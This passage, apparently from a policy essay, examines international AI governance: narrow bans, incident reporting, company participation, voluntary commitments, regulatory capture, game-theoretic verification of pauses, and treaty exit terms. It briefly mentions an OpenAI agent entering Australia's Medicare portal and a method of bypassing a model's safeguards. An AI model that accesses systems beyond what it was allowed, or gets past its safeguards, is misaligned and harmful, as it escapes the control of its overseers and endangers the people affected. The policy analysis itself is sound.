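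The United States also opposes a comprehensive treaty on AI. In September 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council to share good practice and not pursue global regulation (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). At the same meeting Amodei asked governments to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He also proposed ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments, along with common testing standards and a system for reporting serious incidents (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

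A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons has a fair chance of being agreed because it would require states to give up little beyond what they have already renounced. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system (Fluegel, 2025). But the ban alone might achieve little, because the convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method, including AI. A new agreement would add the most if it required developers to test their models and suppliers to screen their orders.

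Narrow agreements can also move a danger elsewhere. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, so they left those tests out of the treaty and continued them for decades. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the three countries from developing new warheads.

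Sometimes no agreement fully covers a risk. As the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, manufacturers replaced many of them with HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change covered HFCs but required only developed countries to cut emissions. Governments closed the gap in 2016 by adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, almost 30 years after they first signed it.

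Narrow bans on AI use in biological or military weapons would also not cover the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal. An AI system that speeds up AI research might fall outside every narrow ban, because the research itself hurts nobody.

Governments could cover such cases by keeping the bans narrow and the duty to report incidents broad. At the Security Council meeting, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and Altman and Amodei also called for international reporting. Governments would not have to agree in advance on which harms to ban, and they could use the reports to see where they needed another agreement. They would still have to decide which incidents were too small for companies to have to report.

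## Inclusion: companies and poorer countries at the negotiating table

A duty to report incidents would fall on companies, but under traditional diplomacy only governments would negotiate it. Under the inclusion principle that Bremmer and Suleyman propose in *The AI power paradox*, companies would also join the negotiations and sign the agreements. Companies would not have the same rights as states, some subjects would be reserved for governments, and states would keep the final veto. Scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would also take part.

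Bremmer and Suleyman expect that including companies in negotiations will prevent a pattern from earlier technology regulation, in which governments left companies alone until they overstepped and then punished them with harsh rules.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has worked in a similar way since 1919. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, and each votes separately on new labour conventions. A convention binds only the states that ratify it. However, an ILO employers' delegate speaks for a whole country's businesses, while a handful of AI companies would speak for themselves.

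### The technopolar thesis and its critics

Bremmer set out the idea behind this proposal in *The Technopolar Moment* (Foreign Affairs, 2021). He argued that the largest technology companies exercise a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they decide what people can do there. After rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended a sitting president's accounts without an order from any court or legislature.

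Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order*, published in Foreign Policy, that companies still depend on states, which make the law and control territory and armed force. China had demonstrated this dependence in November 2020, when its regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that China may be an exception, but the American government also demonstrated this dependence in June 2026.

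On 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

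Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It objected that the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass, but it obeyed. On 30 June the department lifted the controls (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the security of future models, and the department reserved the right to require licences again (The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*). That month OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though Altman complained about "the government picking the customers".

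The Pentagon had less success when it used its power as a customer. In talks over a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it. A federal judge in California ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of defence work, although other federal agencies may still use it (ETV Bharat's *US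 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

These cases are hard to square with Bremmer and Suleyman's claim that the AI revolution "will take place outside government". A weaker version of the claim survives, because the government could command Anthropic but also needed its product and knowledge. The California judge found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Anthropic's technology works. Claude was also so deeply embedded in military systems that the Pentagon kept using it for its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

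Only the US government had this power, however. When it gave its order in June, Anthropic's customers in every other country lost both models, and their governments had no say. The case for having companies sign agreements therefore depends on what their home governments are willing to do. If the United States and China agreed on a rule, each could impose it on its own companies, but if either refused, other governments would have to deal with that country's companies directly.

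### What a company's signature means in law

A company cannot be a party to a treaty in the ordinary sense. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers agreements between states, and a 1986 convention covers those involving international organisations, but neither covers agreements with companies. In 1952, after Iran had nationalised a British oil company, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that the company's concession from Iran was also a treaty between the two governments. The court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

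The weakest alternative is a public pledge. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, but it would struggle to do so with a vague promise about safety research. Foreign governments could not enforce the pledge.

A contract is stronger. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed a binding accord on factory safety. The unions later took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, and both settled. The World Health Organization (WHO) also signs contracts with vaccine makers, which get access to flu samples and in return promise it a share of their vaccines in a pandemic.

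Treaties can also bind companies through their home states. Under the OECD's 1997 convention against bribery, each member state must make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors can take these companies to court even though the companies did not sign the convention. Bremmer and Suleyman do not specify which kind of signature they mean, and AI companies have so far mostly given the weakest kind.

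### What the companies have promised

| Commitment | Who signed | Main promises | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect their weights, help people recognise AI-generated content | Some outside testing, arranged by the company |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, set limits on severe risks, hold back any model that cannot stay within them | None required |
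| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and 6 companies | Monitor models, with an internal team and a board committee to oversee this | An external auditor or evaluator for each company |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | At least 9 governments and 10 companies | Disclose known risks, be able to shut models down, share information about serious incidents | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |

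Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the first set in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed marking scheme and graded all 16 companies on what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe, but other governments cannot rely on a promise they cannot check.

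The companies promised at Seoul to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. By March, 12 had done so, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. SaferAI later assessed those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people, and gave them scores of 8 to 35 per cent. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but SaferAI also calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already found in the other frameworks.

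Chinese companies, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), joined the Seoul commitments, although Zhipu was not one of the 12. The commitments also show how quickly a company's signature can lose its value. Inflection signed in May 2024, two months after Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff.

No authority can punish a company for breaking these promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing a detailed safety report. Google denied this, and nothing further happened. Even so, the commitments made it normal for companies to publish safety frameworks, and California then required large developers to publish them.

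The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the monitoring works. The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also names no common auditor or testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

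### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closest to what Bremmer and Suleyman proposed, since companies and heads of government signed the same text. President Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026. The first reports counted six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Dutch government's list the next day added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted one of the companies, Sakana AI. Macron later claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX.

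The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) deals with several gaps in existing law. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including models in training or internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm that crosses borders. Both agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

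But many of the promises have loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company carry on as before. The signatories merely "recognize the value" of better incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak. Macron wants to make agreement to the Call's principles a condition of access to markets. If the EU or another large market wrote that into law, companies would have a strong reason to sign, but no government has yet done so.

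The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call when it was published, even though the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had both signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. Similarly, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. Companies seem more willing to make promises at home than to foreign governments. Some companies did take part in the Paris Call, but the two governments that could have compelled the absent companies had not signed it.

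### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules are bent to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. A rule may be worth a fortune to a few companies while costing each member of the public very little, so the companies have far more reason to organise and lobby. AI companies also hold most of the technical knowledge, and regulators who depend on them for information may come to share their view of the problem.

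Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. Fifteen pointed to agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems governments discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research. The interviews show what informed observers worry about, but they do not measure how often companies succeed.

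The records of particular laws are more direct evidence. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that TIME obtained. The final AI Act did not classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. But Google and Microsoft had argued for the same outcome, so nobody can say how much any one company achieved. In 2023 the French developer Mistral opposed binding rules for general-purpose models with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister, and France, Germany and Italy then took a similar position. The rules passed, but were weaker than the European Parliament had wanted.

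AI companies do not all want the same rules. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers who put over $100 million behind Leading the Future, an American political group that opposes strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards. Strict rules can also serve a company's interests. When Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 to license the most powerful models, critics replied that licences would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

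The same suspicion applies to Bremmer and Suleyman's essay, given Suleyman's position at Inflection. His interest does not make the argument wrong, but he and Bremmer say little about how to prevent capture, beyond telling governments to guard against it and proposing that other groups also get a seat at the negotiating table.

Bremmer and Suleyman's model of an inclusive forum was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with researchers and campaigners. DeepMind and other companies founded it in 2016, with Suleyman as one of its first two chairs. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes, which suggests that giving civil society seats is not enough to influence companies.

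A stronger safeguard is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own inspectors, which the White House accord allows. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the usual system, the factories hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less. Evaluating AI is harder than measuring pollution, but a government could assign and pay evaluators in the same way.

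Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside governments, funding research independently of industry and making companies disclose more of their lobbying. The WHO's 2003 tobacco treaty goes much further and requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. AI regulators could not shut companies out so completely, because they need what the companies know. They could take evidence from developers and let them comment on drafts, but exclude them from the vote on where to set a danger threshold.

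### What countries without frontier developers want

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. Bremmer and Suleyman predict that these countries' access to AI will depend on their relations with a few rich companies and states, and warn that this could worsen existing inequalities. University of Oxford researchers found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. The order against Anthropic showed how precarious access can be for everyone else.

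At the UN, many Western governments and campaigners first treated AI as a matter of human rights, while developing countries wanted to discuss economic development. Renata Dwan told Goldberg in an interview that these countries asked for access to the technology, the capacity to use it and inclusion in decisions. Those who distrusted talk of AI safety were thinking of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons and forbids them to the rest. Dwan thinks agreement on the need to manage AI's risks is now growing, though it is very new.

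The disagreement is partly about what counts as a risk. A country with few doctors may lose more from slow adoption than from a faulty medical chatbot. Limits on open-weight models, which it can run cheaply and without anyone's permission, would also hurt it more than they would hurt the United States. But a poor country would suffer from an engineered disease as much as any other, and would have less money to defend its hospitals against AI-assisted hackers. It therefore has good reason to want safety rules, as long as they don't shut it out.

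António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned at a summit in Barbados late in 2026 that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", dpa-AFX reports. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the same meeting that AI needed to spread faster in the global South. Faster adoption there would help poorer countries and also increase Microsoft's sales.

Even when countries have a place in negotiations, attending can be expensive. In July, 170 countries took part in a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026), who heads the Partnership on AI, and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, ask for a trust fund so that poorer governments and their researchers can attend such meetings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already has one.

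### Whether wider membership slows agreement

More participants mean more interests to reconcile, and the two Paris texts suggest that who signs depends on the subject. In February 2025, people from over 100 countries attended a summit whose main declaration promised to "bridge digital divides" (AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025)). About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused (BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*). Britain said the text did not deal adequately with national security. Britain did sign the 2026 Paris Call, which was mainly about dangerous models, but the first nine governments to sign included only one from Africa and none from Latin America.

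Under a consensus rule, a powerful state can block agreement in a large group as easily as in a small one. The talks on autonomous weapons showed that small countries are not always the obstacle.

Negotiations with many countries can also take years because poorer countries want something in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its bird flu samples with the WHO because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members took until 2011 to agree on how to exchange samples for vaccines. The Montreal Protocol on ozone started with a smaller group, with only 24 countries and the European Community signing on the first day in 1987. China and India stayed out, even though the protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Both joined soon after the richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the change.

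An AI agreement could begin the same way, with the states that have frontier developers, and then offer other countries computing power, models and defensive tools in return for following the rules. The ozone fund used public money, but companies control access to the best AI models, so they would have to promise it in contracts, as the vaccine makers did. Washington would also have to promise not to cut off that access overnight again.

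## Impermeability: entry, exit and verification of an international agreement

Before a government gives anything up for an AI agreement, it will want to know how it would detect cheating by another member and what would happen if one left. Bremmer and Suleyman address both questions under the principle of impermeability. They argue that the rules should cover every country and the whole supply chain, and that the agreement should be easy to join and hard to leave.

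Some of these demands conflict. Governments have a reason not to join an agreement that is very hard to leave. Rules for every user of AI would also need far more inspectors than rules for the few factories that make the most advanced chips.

### Borrowing from arms control

*The AI power paradox* treats the comparison with nuclear arms control as outdated. Yet it proposes applying arms control's verification methods, which parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement, to advanced chips and data centres.

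The two positions are compatible if inspectors deal only with hardware and catch a forbidden model before its developer has finished training it.

Bremmer and Suleyman write in F&D that they expect even AI hardware to be harder to verify than nuclear weapons were. Nuclear inspectors can swab a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work stopped, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one used for a permitted purpose, such as recommending films.

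The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the arms control approach. It argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and talent. But recent proposals would count some of those inputs, chips above all. The institute's political objection is harder to answer. It believes that China is behind in both models and hardware, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. How much China could gain depends on how soon the others would notice.

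### Why the speed of detection matters

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4. If the two play repeatedly, each can threaten to race in every later round if it catches the other cheating.

Whether the threat works depends on how much a state cares about the future. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts on a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now. If cheating goes unnoticed for k periods, a cheat gets 4 in each of them and 1 in every period after that. The two choices are then worth:

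- Keeping the agreement: 3 ÷ (1 − δ)
- Cheating: (4 − 3δᵏ) ÷ (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

| Periods before detection | Lowest discount factor at which restraint lasts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.87 |

The discount factor reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the contest will continue, because a threat of later retaliation does not deter if the contest will be over by then. Suppose each period is three months, and a government values the next quarter at 95 per cent of this one but sees a 20 per cent chance each quarter that someone will win the race for good. Its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, so it would only just keep the agreement if its rival needed a year to detect a violation. Governments that expect superintelligence soon therefore need faster inspections.

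Harsher penalties can compensate for slow detection. If a cheat gets s per period after detection instead of 1, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/(4 − s). If sanctions reduce s to −4, a state whose cheating would go unnoticed for four periods needs a discount factor of only 0.59 to comply. However, the other parties must be willing to impose the sanctions, which usually hurt them too.

This game assumes that the victim can always get back to a payoff of 1 by racing again. That might not be possible if the cheater is already far enough ahead, so detection also has to come before the cheater's lead becomes decisive.

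### An agreement with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long that would give the victim. Two countries pause AI development but continue their safety research. If the trailing country secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart before its rival overtakes it. This response window starts at 12 months, the catch-up time given earlier.

The window shrinks during the pause even if neither country cheats, because both keep installing chips. In Gan's scenario, their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later can therefore use more chips and catch up in less time, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

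Gan then calculates how effective inspections must be to deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 from a successful pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught within the window is enough, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or just under 2.5. A shorter window makes monitoring more expensive, because inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of catching a cheat. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by avoiding the race.

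| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. If the countries also verified that both were doing the same safety research, the pause would be safer and therefore worth more, so it could last until month 25.5. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

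The obvious remedy is to limit chips as well as research. In Gan's equations, the window shrinks only because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking.

Closely matched rivals have less time. If the country behind had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's baseline cost no agreement could begin. This bears on the National Institute for Public Policy's objection, because although a mutual pause would not let China close the visible gap, every chip it installed during the pause would help it catch up faster if it later broke the agreement.

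Monitoring that is enough to deter a government from cheating may also not be enough to stop one that tries. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than three times the amount either country would pay for.

The victim of cheating must also be willing to restart the race. The payoffs above assume fairly mild risks, but in the more pessimistic scenario on which Gan bases the model, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let its rival cheat than race against it, and the rival would know that. The threat to race becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and the agreement then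 lasts only until month 10.4.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The result also depends on treating a temporary lead as a victory. In the same scenario, a leader that failed to notice the cheating for three years would still build the final, most powerful system first, because the cheater stops benefiting from the leader's discoveries after overtaking the leader. The shrinking window is a more robust finding, since it follows from the growth of computing power and would appear with other payoffs too.

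### What inspectors could check

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would use almost every known method of verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

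Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building. Running perfectly, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level of computation. The American rule on rented chips starts at about 750 H100s.

| What to check | Main methods | How mature they are |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Factory records, serial numbers, notice of every transfer | Close to usable, because few factories make them |
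| Chips already sold | Registers, customs data, searches, signals from the chip | Patchy |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Good for large sites, weak for small ones |
| Training runs | Advance reports, inspectors on site, rerunning part of the work | Researchers have tested parts of this, but rival states have not |
| Uses of finished models | Usage records, monitoring devices attached to chips | Early research |
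| Secret projects | Intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | Long used in arms control, but unpredictable |

New chips are the easiest to track because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Existing chips are much harder to trace. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so the difference between the low and high estimates is enough for many training runs of that size. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to find and register their chips, which looks optimistic.

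Chips could help report their own location. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that responds to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. Nvidia developed optional software of this kind in 2025. But that summer, after American legislators proposed location checks, the Chinese government had already summoned the company to explain whether its chips contained tracking or shutdown features. Beijing would probably not trust an American chip to report on China, and Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

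Large data centres show up in satellite images and use a great deal of electricity. But images can't show what the chips inside are doing, so the draft treaty would let inspectors in. They should be able to reach every declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

Inspectors could check a training run with a method that Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described in 2023. The developer hands over its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors choose one interval at random, repeat that part of the training and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. This confirms that the declared run took place. To rule out a second, secret run, they also have to account for the chips' remaining time. If 10,000 chips worked for 30 days and the declared runs explain only 20 of those days, the developer has to explain the other ten days.

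Checking how AI is used is the hardest part of verification. The same chip can train a model, serve customers or plan a military operation, and training now involves having the model answer huge numbers of questions, which looks much like serving customers. For some promises, there is nothing to inspect. Counting chips could not show, for example, whether a human was involved in a military decision, as Trump and Xi have agreed one should be.

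Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal violations that hardware monitoring misses. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Their treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Whistleblowing would probably work better in some countries than in others, since a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would run a far greater risk than an American one.

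In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review for the RAND Corporation, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent verification methods, three based on chips or devices attached to them and three based on people. If one method failed to detect a violation, another might still do so. But they found that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. Scher and colleagues likewise describe remote checks on chips as at an early stage and would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access. Rendall and colleagues expect that very capable AI systems could one day help monitor arms control agreements.

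Better methods would not remove a basic obstacle that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described in 2020. They argued that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a data centre is not training a forbidden model also learns where the centre is and how to disable it. Gan's model includes only the money spent on monitoring, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it is.

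### Who would run the treaty

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would form an executive council in which each has a veto. A technical body below the council could tighten the compute limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because compute limits alone would fail as training became more efficient.

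If a member suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve every such inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Even so, no member has ever requested one, perhaps because the accuser could be embarrassed if it were wrong or reveal a spy if it were right.

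Under the draft, if diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could sabotage or bomb a project that was heading for superintelligence, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. The United States and China might accept such a clause for use against smaller countries, but it is hard to imagine either accepting a strike by the other on its own territory because a treaty allowed it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of their treaty's drawbacks. It would end the American lead, risk exposing secrets and give governments surveillance powers they could abuse. They believe the treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they concede that governments lacked the political will and propose starting with smaller steps.

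### Reasons to join

The Montreal Protocol on ozone penalised countries that stayed out and paid poorer ones to join. From 1990 its members stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and later they also stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. These measures grew stronger with every new member. If complying costs a country 30 and losing trade with the whole world would cost it 100, it should join once members account for 30 per cent of its trade. The threat was serious from the start because the protocol could take effect only when countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals had ratified it.

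AI chips would suit the same treatment, because their supply chain runs through few countries. Under the MIRI draft, non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, while members would keep access for permitted uses. A country or bloc with a large market could also admit only models from developers who follow the rules, as President Macron has suggested for the Paris Call.

These incentives would work best on countries that buy their AI from others. China is already restricting imports of American chips to build up its own industry, so offering access to them is unlikely to persuade it. The United States hardly needs anyone else's models. For both countries, the main reason to join would be fear of what the other might build.

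### Ways out

Exit terms have received less attention than the limits themselves. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed the termination clauses of earlier arms control and environmental treaties. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. The table lists some of these treaties, along with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, whose collapse FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* describes as part of a wider breakdown in relations.

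| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
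| New START, 2010 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

An AI agreement would be pointless without the United States, which has left three of these six treaties, one of them twice. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions for leaving.

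Finke recommends that an agreement to limit training compute run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members did not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice.

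The conditions for relaxing the limit would be difficult to write. A period without accidents would be easy to measure, but it would prove little about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. Finke therefore prefers to set the limit first and work out the conditions later.

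A known end date also weakens the threat that deters both sides from cheating. In the last period of the game described above, neither state can punish the other afterwards, so both race. Since they will race then anyway, they have nothing to gain by holding back in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. The possibility of an extension helps because it leaves the end uncertain. Finke points to a more practical version of the problem, in which companies that expect the limit to lapse would spend the final months preparing to exceed it.

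Finke's four-month withdrawal period and the 12-month period in the MIRI draft serve different purposes. Finke wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about four months, so members must be able to leave within that time. He would not allow withdrawal at all if every country able to compete had joined. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to limit the danger from a member that leaves. That country would have to spend its year of notice handing over or disabling its larger groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, and could be attacked later if it resumed dangerous work.

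Bremmer and Suleyman's call for costly exit favours the stricter version, but a government leaving because it felt in danger would be the least likely to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues mention a more reliable arrangement, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. Each country could then enforce the treaty, but could also cripple the other's AI industry in an unrelated crisis. Few governments would accept such a switch, but many might accept Finke's shorter commitment. An open departure is also less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other members learn of it immediately and can begin to respond.

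### Alternatives to a universal treaty

A set of narrower agreements would be easier to reach than a universal treaty but would give up the aim of leaving no gaps. The Carnegie Endowment paper proposes that these agreements include arrangements to deter states and other groups from destabilising uses of AI.

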